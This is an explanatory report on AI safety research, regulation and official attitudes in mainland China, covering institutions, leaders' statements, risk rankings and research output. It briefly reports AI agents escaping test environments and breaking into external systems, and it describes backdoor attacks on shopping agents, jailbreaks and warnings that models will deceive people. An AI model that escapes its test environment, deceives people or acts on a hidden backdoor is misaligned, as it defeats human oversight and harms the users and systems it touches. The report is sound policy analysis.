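# AI safety research and governance in mainland China, and Chinese participation in treaty verification

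## Background: what "AI safety" means in China and who decides

AI safety in mainland China is the work that Chinese scientists, officials and companies do to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It includes laboratory research, tests of AI models, regulation, and talks with other countries. Chinese developers make some of the world's most capable models and release many of them for anyone to download, so the care they take affects people far outside China. At summits in May and September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold government talks on AI. If those talks ever led to limits on the technology, each government would want to check that the other was complying, which would require technical experts in both countries.

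### The word anquan

The Chinese word anquan (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists usually use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against deliberate harm. For AI, the Shanghai news outlet Sixth Tone classes human control over the system as safety, and matters such as content and cybersecurity as security.

Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" each time the Chinese word for both appears. China's national standard for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Its Chinese drafters used "security" in its English title. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology chose "safety" because they thought the drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen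 problems.

Two of the risks covered by Chinese AI policy, loss of control and backdoors, would be familiar to a safety researcher in London or San Francisco. Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system, is a safety risk in the plain English sense. It features prominently in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding document from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework's drafters proposed "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. Backdoors are a security risk, because they involve someone tampering with a model so that a hidden trigger makes it misbehave. The national standard requires companies to inspect their models for them regularly.

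Most foreign AI safety work has no counterpart to the Chinese rules on forbidden political content. An appendix to the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard lists 31 risks, and the first eight are classed as violations of "socialist core values". The first is incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. Foreign companies also try to filter out some of the eight, such as promoting terrorism. To test for the 31 risks, a company must write at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 on each of the political risks, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of every risk on the list. A model can also fail by being too cautious. The company needs another 500 questions that the model should not refuse, on subjects that include China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The 31 risks do not include loss of control or help with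 building weapons of mass destruction.

The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and official language, looked at sample questions that one of the bodies behind the standard helped write, in which advocacy of human rights is treated as a possible threat to state power. The group then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu AI and DeepSeek returned stock statements about the government's protection of minority cultures. Alibaba's model named some programmes but added praise for the government's own. One question to three models is limited evidence, though the order of the official list supports the same conclusion.

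The China Media Project warns against assuming that Chinese companies and officials mean what Western researchers mean when they promise "AI safety". Sheehan and Singer partly agree. They write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules, and they do not expect that to change, but they also see officials trying to address large-scale risks early. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the May 2026 summit, Sheehan dates this wider view to roughly the previous two years, when regulators began to address psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents. The two readings are compatible because anquan has kept its political meaning while gaining others. The political meaning carries more regulatory force, since a company must satisfy the regulator on political content before it can launch a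 model, while the 2025 passages on loss of control are guidance.

### Other terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it refers to change as AI improves. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks.

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Sheehan and Singer describe Framework 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the dangers this creates, such as the risk that criminals could more easily train their own malicious models.

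Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I and unofficial talks between experts Track II. American and Chinese officials held Track I talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint statements, are Track II.

### Who decides

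Formal authority over AI is spread across many bodies, but the Communist Party holds the political power. It exercises that power through direct lines of command and through Party committees inside state organisations, according to Sheehan, whose public map of the system is the most useful available. He cautions that parts of the map are informed speculation, since outsiders can see little of the internal politics.

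Party commissions rank above the ministries, and a senior leader chairs each one. Cai Qi, President Xi Jinping's chief of staff, chairs the cyberspace commission, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang chairs the science and technology commission. The commissions give direction and approval but seldom work on the details. The ministries and agencies below them have issued nearly all of China's AI regulations, while the State Council, the country's cabinet, has issued the major development plans.

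| Body | Main role in AI |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules; TC260 and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, work under it |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy; has coordinated AI policy across ministries since about 2023, without a public mandate |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Advises the leadership on where the science is going; funds large national projects |
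| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Leads on industrial uses; co-signs the CAC's rules; oversees CAICT, a think tank that tests AI models |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) | Leads AI diplomacy, which its Department of Arms Control coordinates |
| Ministry of Public Security (MPS) | Runs the police; enforces rules on network security and cybercrime |
| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Runs foreign intelligence; takes part in tests related to cyber vulnerabilities |

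The CAC matters most for rules on AI models. It is also the office of the Party's cyberspace commission, which gives it a short reporting line to Xi. The China Media Project instead places it under the Party's Propaganda Department. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of that department, which makes the confusion understandable. His two posts also help explain why a software regulator is so concerned with the content that software produces.

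The security services also have an interest. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, said a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks was needed soon, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

TC260 and CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, do much of the technical work. TC260 turns broad policy into standards detailed enough for engineers to apply. CAICT runs evaluations that companies can register for, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes. Zhou Bowen chairs TC260's new working group on AI safety. He also directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the country's main state-backed research centres. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the group's vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the police ministry and a centre that evaluates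 the security of information technology.

Other state-backed laboratories that work on safety include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which the scientist Zeng Yi runs under the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Universities and private companies are further from the centre of government, but they help write the rules. About forty organisations drafted the 2025 national standard, including eight universities, such as Tsinghua and Peking. The companies included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, so a company may help design the test that its own model has to pass.

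China has no single body that both understands frontier risks and can give orders about them. The Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap", because the people who can test a model are not the people who set national priorities. It finds much the same gap in Washington. Sheehan adds that the Chinese officials and experts best placed to talk to Americans often hold little power at home.

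### How independent universities and think tanks are

Chinese universities have some freedom to choose what they study, but very little institutional independence. Under Article 39 of China's Higher Education Law, the president of a state-run university works under the leadership of the university's Party committee. Many of the best-known experts hold or have held official posts. Xue Lan, founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. The institute's honorary dean, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister.

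The term "think tank" is used loosely here. CAICT is called one, though it belongs to a ministry's system. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network that represents China abroad as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, is formally outside the government. But people in the field told Sheehan that it comes under the NDRC, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that its leaders had official support, though the exact relationship was unclear.

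Officials listen to these experts because they are close to the state, but observers disagree about how much the experts influence policy. The foreign ministry has little technical capacity of its own, so it relies heavily on Tsinghua's institute and others like it. In 2024 leading Chinese experts pressed the government to create an AI safety institute, and the government responded by setting up CnAISDA. But Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes an intense academic debate that seems to have limited influence on policy. The two accounts may concern different people, since experts whom officials invite to draft a document can shape its wording, while a professor who publishes an article may well have no effect on policy.

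A foreign partner can reasonably start by assuming that a Chinese professor can speak frankly about technical risk, including loss of control, but cannot commit the government to anything. The professor also has strong reasons to keep to the government's position on politically sensitive questions.

Few organisations working on AI safety in China are outside the state. The most visible is Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that runs its own tests of frontier models, publishes the AI Safety in China newsletter and connects Chinese and foreign experts. It has kept close to official institutions, and in 2025 it worked with the Shanghai AI Laboratory to write a framework for managing frontier risks. Its reports are among the main English-language sources on the field, so much of what foreigners know about AI safety in China comes through one organisation that needs to be able to keep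 working in Beijing.

### Timeline

- **15 August 2023.** The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) take effect. The heads of six other state bodies have co-signed them.
- **November 2023.** China signs the Bletchley Declaration, a statement by governments on the risks of frontier AI, at a summit in Britain. Concordia AI covers the decision in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024).
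- **May 2024.** Chinese and American officials hold their first government dialogue on AI, in Geneva.
- **9 September 2024.** TC260 releases the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework.
- **November 2024.** In Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirm that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **February 2025.** CnAISDA makes its debut around the AI summit in Paris.
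- **15 September 2025.** TC260 and CNCERT release version 2.0 of the framework. Version 3.0 follows a year later, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports on it on 23 September 2026.
- **13–15 May 2026.** President Donald Trump visits China, and the two governments agree to set up an AI dialogue, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.
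- **July 2026.** Xi attends the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai and endorses a new intergovernmental body for AI with its seat in the city, as Hsiao (2026), in *China moves to institutionalize its vision for global AI governance*, reports.
- **September 2026.** Trump and Xi meet again. Their governments agree on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House also announces a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that is to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports.

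## What Chinese scientists and officials say about severe AI risk

Some of China's most eminent computer scientists have said publicly that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for measures to prevent loss of control over AI. But one state think tank ranks that danger fairly low. In September 2026 the foreign ministry and state newspapers reacted with hostility when American executives called for slower development.

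### Scientists who warn of catastrophe

The bluntest warnings come from Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In July 2023 he told the United Nations Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and long term, and that nobody had yet given a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, a practical reason to protect people. The same year he signed an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments. In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said there was no practical way to make a superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. These statements all appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a collection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI published the collection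 in April 2026 and updated it in October.

Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua professor who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". He called for attention to existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*, warns that unchecked AI development could end in large-scale loss of life and even human extinction. Its co-authors include Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua.

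Xue studies public policy, and his remarks are more about institutions. MIRI counts him among those worried about the deadly potential of superhuman AI, but it quotes only his complaint that agreements on AI are fragmented and less effective than they should be.

Yao, Zeng and Xue are establishment figures who all help to lead CnAISDA. Chinese scientists also took up the subject years before the diplomacy of 2026. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was writing about advanced AI as early as 2015. The Carnegie Endowment treats a paper and later lectures by the computer scientist Gao Wen as an early sign that influential Chinese scientists were thinking about catastrophic risks from AI.

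The concern has spread to lawyers and policy specialists. Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in a journal essay that the State Council should have legal power to suspend the development or use of AI systems that threaten human survival, with strict conditions on that power to prevent abuse. In November 2025 Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a report by about 40 Chinese and foreign experts for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. They proposed international emergency procedures that could include stopping dangerous experiments and withdrawing models. AI Safety in China, which describes both documents, found that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety.

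It is hard to tell how many ordinary researchers agree with Zeng or Yao, because the quotations come from famous people. Other researchers' silence is also weak evidence of their views. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quiet of the Chinese debate to "control, not consent".

Some of the people who build the models sound much less worried. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs (2026), who reports both remarks in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but have not absorbed the idea of systems far beyond it.

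### What the leaders have said

For years Chinese leaders asked that AI be "safe, reliable and controllable". The Carnegie Endowment concluded from the context that they mostly meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. It found the first hint of concern about frontier systems in September 2021, in ethical norms from an expert committee of the science ministry.

The official report of a Central Committee meeting in July 2024 listed AI risks alongside biohazards and natural disasters and called for monitoring AI safety, according to an article in *The Economist* that MIRI quoted in April 2026. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. He was warning about a race between countries, not about machines that disobey. He offered to work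 on robust rules through the United Nations, so that AI would become an "Ali Baba's treasure cave" and not a "Pandora's Box".

Xi Jinping said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that AI was advancing so fast that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, counts safety as one of the speech's four pillars, along with innovation and development, exchange between civilisations, and global governance.

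Specialists disagree about how much to read into the phrase "under human control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, notes that Chinese policy has long required "controllability", which can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. She finds "loss of control" (失控) more interesting because she knows of no earlier occasion when Xi used it specifically about AI, though in January 2026 he used it about future technologies in general.

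Xi also distinguished risks inherent in AI from secondary risks that follow from it, which Arcesati takes as a possible sign of worry about flaws in the models themselves. But she doubts that the leadership shares the foreign concern with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal published an essay with a broader idea of human control, which included preserving human judgement and power. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* is more confident than Arcesati and credits Xi with putting technical AI safety on the highest policy agenda.

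On 16 November 2026 the same journal, *Qiushi*, published a much starker warning in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay by 青原 (Qing Yuan) on how to meet the challenges of governing AI globally. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid growth in AI's abilities, systems might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage on 27 November in a shorter article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

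According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. Some Chinese readers take the key term (智能爆发) more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The essay may also reflect the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and it does not call for slowing AI down.

The warning takes up one sentence in a long essay. The essay first discusses forged recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. After the warning, it criticizes export controls and exclusive clubs of countries, which the author blames for the mistrust that blocks joint work on military AI and risk assessment. The author wants firm red lines and AI always under human control, but advises starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public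 health monitoring and disaster relief. Those projects would do little about models that escape human constraints.

### Lower priorities and hostile replies

A year before the *Qiushi* essay, the state think tank CAICT had weighed loss of control against other dangers and placed it in the lower half of its list. Its 58-page report of 24 November 2025 suggests ranking risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood, and the maturity of the technology involved. AI Safety in China summarises the result:

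| Priority | Risks | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| High | Serious risks already present in current systems (no examples given) | High severity, high likelihood |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Fairly low severity, high likelihood, mature technology |
| Medium-low | Loss of control and self-awareness in artificial general intelligence | Very high severity, low likelihood in the near term, immature technology |
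| Low | Risks from uses still at the trial stage, or with limited reach | Limited threat so far |

CAICT recommended long-term monitoring of loss-of-control risks and technical preparation for them. The report, whose four authors have affiliations that include the industry and police ministries, also listed "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of more capable models, as ChinAI notes.

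The ranking depends heavily on the estimate that loss of control is unlikely soon, and two incidents in 2026 give reason to doubt that estimate. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes both incidents. If CAICT applied the same method today, it could rank loss of control differently even if it still considered the potential harm just as severe.

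Official language turned hostile in September 2026, when the warnings came from American companies. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Two days later foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

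The Chinese text is a little milder than the English. *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (吴 and 曹, 2026) quotes Guo as saying that spreading "threat narratives" of any kind serves nobody's interests, which could cover warnings about China as well as warnings about AI. The next day, a reporter asked Guo how China itself assessed the risks. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he replied that AI's rapid development made it all the more important to develop it for good, and that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone.

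The *Global Times*, a Party-run newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at curbing Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Later that week, the *Global Times* quoted Chinese experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Its reporters also pointed out that the companies asking for restraint were still buying computing power, launching models and preparing to sell shares (Global Times, 2026, *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks*). This is a fair objection that critics outside China could also make.

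The ministry and the newspapers rejected a slowdown proposed by American companies that compete with Chinese ones, but they did not deny that AI is dangerous. The *Global Times* reporters conceded that there were legitimate safety concerns. The "Cold War" editorial argued that shutting China out of global AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control of AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* (2026).

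China's security services may see a powerful American model as a severe AI risk in itself. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure, AsiaOne reports. In April he published a long article in *Qiushi* on six kinds of threat to China, including the technology contest between great powers. Trivium China (2026) quotes his view that the use of AI in the war between the United States, Israel and Iran showed its "tremendous impact" on future warfare.

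Many other officials talk about AI mainly as a source of growth. The first of Xi's four themes in Shanghai was innovation and development, and Arcesati writes in DigiChina that the Party has high economic expectations for robots and other physical AI. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China noted that Xi also renewed China's commitment to open-source AI, despite the safety concerns. She sees a commercial and political reason for this, since cheap, open Chinese models could make much of the world dependent on Chinese technology.

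### Concern, diplomacy or catching up

MIRI reads the official statements as showing a consistent willingness to cooperate since at least 2017. Its best evidence is the range of people who have spoken, from Xi and the premier to ambassadors, standards writers and scientists. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, made a more specific demand than diplomacy required, telling the Security Council that humans must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

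However, the collection is an advocate's selection. MIRI updated it a month after the foreign ministry's "fear-mongering" remark without adding the remark or CAICT's ranking. Several entries are general calls for global rules, such as Premier Li Qiang's 2025 appeal for a governance framework. A government that wanted influence over AI could make such an appeal without fearing the technology.

Sceptics say China's position in the market explains the same words. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, also writing in DigiChina, argues that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while China's models lagged behind. Now that the models are close to the frontier, Lu argues, Beijing needs to show that it shares international concerns if it wants to lead. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. It could also be sincere, since a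 country has more to fear from powerful models once it has its own. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, sees the speech and the documents released around it as an appeal to developing countries.

Reading what Chinese institutions write for each other can help separate concern from diplomacy. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents. It left out international declarations to focus on the positions each country presents at home. Researchers read the documents in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by type of risk and type of governance. Two authors then independently graded the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

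The researchers found that Chinese and American concerns overlapped strongly on unreliable systems and the lack of information for users, moderately on dangerous capabilities, bias, cybersecurity and several other risks, and weakly on privacy. There were still some large differences on dangerous capabilities. Both countries were concerned about chemical and biological weapons, but TC260 included them in a draft standard in 2024 and removed them from a later draft. CAICT tested models on hazardous chemicals under the same heading as gambling and pornography. The researchers found only some evidence of Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade human control, which the American documents covered far more widely.

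The comparison has limits. Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024. On the American side, they relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. Thirteen of the Chinese documents came from companies and only three from Party bodies. The grades are expert judgements, and the researchers had no formal measure of how consistently they sorted the passages.

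The study's age does make it a useful baseline. Five months after the researchers gathered their documents, TC260 published its first framework with an explicit loss-of-control scenario, and it has since expanded its coverage of the subject. Chinese engineers and regulators use these frameworks, so a wish to impress foreigners cannot fully explain why they cover loss of control. However, including a risk in a non-binding document requires little commitment.

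Action that required China to give something up would be better evidence of concern about severe risk. The clearest case would be withholding a leading Chinese model because it was dangerous, since open release brings China so much influence. ChinaTalk cites a July 2026 Reuters report that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the most advanced models. Arcesati warns that such limits might only reflect a fear of leaking technology. A rule that also delayed the models' release inside China would be harder to explain that way.

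Spending and testing offer other clues. Arcesati suggests watching whether Xi's speech leads to more technical safety research or only to tighter control of the industry. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* lists limited resources among CnAISDA's problems. The first version of CAICT's safety benchmark, a standard set of test questions, came out in April 2024 and included tests for a model's desire for power and hostility to humanity. ChinAI found that the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. Schaefer expects Xi's speech to lead to stricter testing before release. If those tests covered loss of control and a failed test could stop a launch, failing would cost companies money.

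Legislation could also constrain the government's own plans if it included the power to halt AI development that Zhou Hui proposed. Sun Xiaobo, a senior foreign ministry official, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation, according to AsiaOne. In diplomacy, Beijing could ask to put loss of control on the agenda and say what it would do in return. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua and favours cooperation, wrote in early September that China had not yet publicly set out a clear agenda for its talks with Washington and had left the United States to propose many of the topics.

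## Research groups, their output and the national safety network

Chinese researchers now publish several times as many papers on frontier AI safety as they did in early 2024. Most of the main groups are in universities, and researchers outside established institutions have very little money. The members of CnAISDA, the national network, do their testing and research under their own names.

### Counting the papers

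The best-known counts of Chinese AI safety papers come from Concordia AI's recurring report, *The State of AI Safety in China*. In the spring 2024 edition, Concordia counted nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, up from 6 a month in the seven months before that. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites the July 2026 edition for later counts of around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026.

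For the 2024 edition, Concordia counted published papers and preprints (drafts posted before peer review) to which Chinese authors had made a substantial contribution. It included only work on large general-purpose models or on AI models for scientific research. It excluded work on autonomous weapons and most of what English speakers would call AI security, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft. A count of everything that Chinese researchers call anquan research would be much larger.

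The rule about large models also excludes many safety papers that use smaller ones. This matters most for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Concordia found little Chinese interpretability research on frontier models, but it noted that many interpretability researchers work on smaller models, so the counting rule partly explains the shortage.

Concordia defines Chinese groups fairly broadly. Its 2024 list of leading groups included Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and a ByteDance team whose relevant work came from researchers in the United States.

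The exact growth rate is uncertain. The 2024 figure is a six-month average, while the later figures, from EconoTimes, are for single months, and a conference deadline can make one month unusually busy. Concordia may also have changed its counting rules between editions. These effects are unlikely to explain most of a nearly fourfold rise, but AI publishing as a whole has also grown quickly, so the counts do not show that safety's share of Chinese AI research has grown.

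Concordia counted only Chinese work, so its figures also cannot show how China compares with other countries. The best available comparison is a judgement by three specialists, who wrote in AI Frontiers in October 2025 that China's AI safety field was still far less mature than America's in both technical work and policy.

Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), a news report on an index of AI papers, says that AI research overall is the most concentrated on fashionable topics in mainland China, while American research covers a wider range. If safety research follows the same pattern, China could produce many papers and still have few people working on some important problems. About 60 percent of the papers in the index involved more than one institution, and many of those partnerships were international. A paper with authors in Beijing and Berkeley could reasonably count toward both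 countries' totals.

### The main groups and what they study

The July 2026 edition identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes. The 2024 edition identified 11. Under the 2024 rules, a group qualified if one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors on at least three of the papers. Those positions usually go to the senior scientists who guided the work. If Concordia kept the threshold at three, groups could meet it more easily as total output grew, so some of the 17 additional groups may already have been doing safety research on a smaller scale in 2024.

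The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the largest contributor, with its name on roughly one paper in ten, though safety is not its main purpose. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) describes it as a government-backed institution that mainly supports the Chinese AI industry and works on technical breakthroughs. The laboratory runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for testing AI models, which includes some safety tests that other groups designed.

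Tsinghua University has several groups, including one led by Huang Minlie that works on conversational AI and others that study language processing and statistical learning. At Peking University, Yang Yaodong works on alignment, including ways for a weaker model to correct a stronger one. Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, both in Shanghai, and Tianjin University also have active groups. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance appears to test Chinese models for safety and acts as a kind of safety institute for the city of Beijing.

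Concordia sorts the papers by research direction, and alignment was the most popular direction in 2024. The examples below all come from *The State of AI Safety in China*.

| Direction | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Control how AI systems tend to behave, and make their actions beneficial | Tianjin University researchers assessed whether developers can control a model's values across languages |
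| Robustness | Keep models safe under attack or with unusual inputs | Shanghai AI Laboratory researchers rewrote ordinary requests as computer code to see whether safety training still held |
| Systemic safety | Reduce wider risks, such as scientific misuse, cyberattacks and deepfakes | Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China built a test for misuse of AI in chemistry |
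| Evaluation | Detect dangerous abilities and tendencies | Tianjin University's OpenEval includes tests for power-seeking and self-awareness |
| Interpretability | Explain how a model works internally | Peking University researchers read beliefs from a model's internal activity |

In one paper on robustness, researchers from Peking University and WeChat AI, a Tencent research team, studied backdoors in AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. A shopping agent, for instance, reads a request, searches a website and chooses a product from the results. A backdoor could make it favour a particular seller. The researchers tried several forms of attack on agents that shopped online and agents that used software tools, and had substantial success with both. The national standard requires models to be checked for backdoors, but a company that checks only its chatbot could miss problems that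 appear when the same model acts as an agent.

In the Peking University paper on beliefs, researchers instead used a linear decoder to try to recover, from a language model's internal activity alone, what the model represented someone as believing. A linear decoder multiplies each measurement of that activity by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it can succeed only if the model represents the information fairly directly. It succeeded, which suggests that language models have some "theory of mind", the ability to keep track of what others believe. This matters for safety because a system would need that ability to deceive people deliberately.

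Much of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's safety work is building tests. Its SALAD-Bench test includes more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and psychological manipulation. Another test, FLAMES, checks for ordinary harmlessness and for Chinese values such as harmony, so the double meaning of anquan appears in the laboratory's research as well as in the regulations.

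In July 2025 the laboratory published tests of Chinese and foreign models for frontier risks, along with the risk management framework it had written with Concordia. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese researchers had previously done little work on strategic deception, AI systems that do research on their own, or the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, software from Britain's AI safety institute. Using the same software makes it easier for researchers in one country to repeat another country's tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, observed that the risks tested and the methods used had moved closer to those of British and American testers.

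The quality of the papers is less well documented than their number. In 2024 Concordia found that 8 of the 11 leading groups had a senior safety researcher who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or who ranked in the top 2 percent of their field by citations. Concordia acknowledged that these measures are incomplete and lag behind current work. They also reflect a scientist's whole career, so they are weak evidence of the quality of the safety papers in particular.

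### Who pays

The state pays for most of this research through the universities and laboratories it supports. Caixin reports that universities and public research institutes are still the main centres of Chinese AI research, while company researchers play a larger role in the United States. Some Chinese companies also pay for safety research, as the papers from ByteDance and WeChat AI show, but a Chinese scientist who wants to study loss of control usually needs a post at an established institution.

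Independent researchers have far fewer options. In an October 2026 ChinaTalk essay quoted by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino describes them as having "basically no money", which he blames on scarce philanthropy and a shortage of full-time jobs. EconoTimes found no figures on how much independent groups receive, so Corvino's description is an informed impression.

Chinese social organisations and Red Cross bodies received donations of money and goods worth an estimated 151 billion yuan in 2023, of which about 14.6 billion went to scientific research. The estimate does not give a separate figure for AI safety. Companies gave more than three-quarters of the total, and a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government has little reason to support an unfamiliar cause with a political side.

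Foreign money could fill some of the gap, but the law makes this difficult. Under China's Overseas NGO Law, a foreign non-profit can operate or fund activities in China only if it registers an office there or works through a Chinese partner on a temporary project. The partner must receive the money through its own bank account and keep separate records of it. In 2023 the government also amended the Charity Law to say that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party.

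Corvino argues that these arrangements favour work inside established institutions. This probably affects which questions people study as well as how many people study them. A university group can easily justify a paper on jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training, because companies and regulators both want the results. It would find it harder to justify several years of work on a risk that CAICT ranks as medium-low.

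Safety teams are short of advanced chips as well as money. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) includes safety evaluation among the activities for which Chinese organisations have limited access to the best AI chips. Testing a frontier model thoroughly can take a lot of computing power, and a safety team has to compete for it with colleagues training the next model.

### Concordia AI

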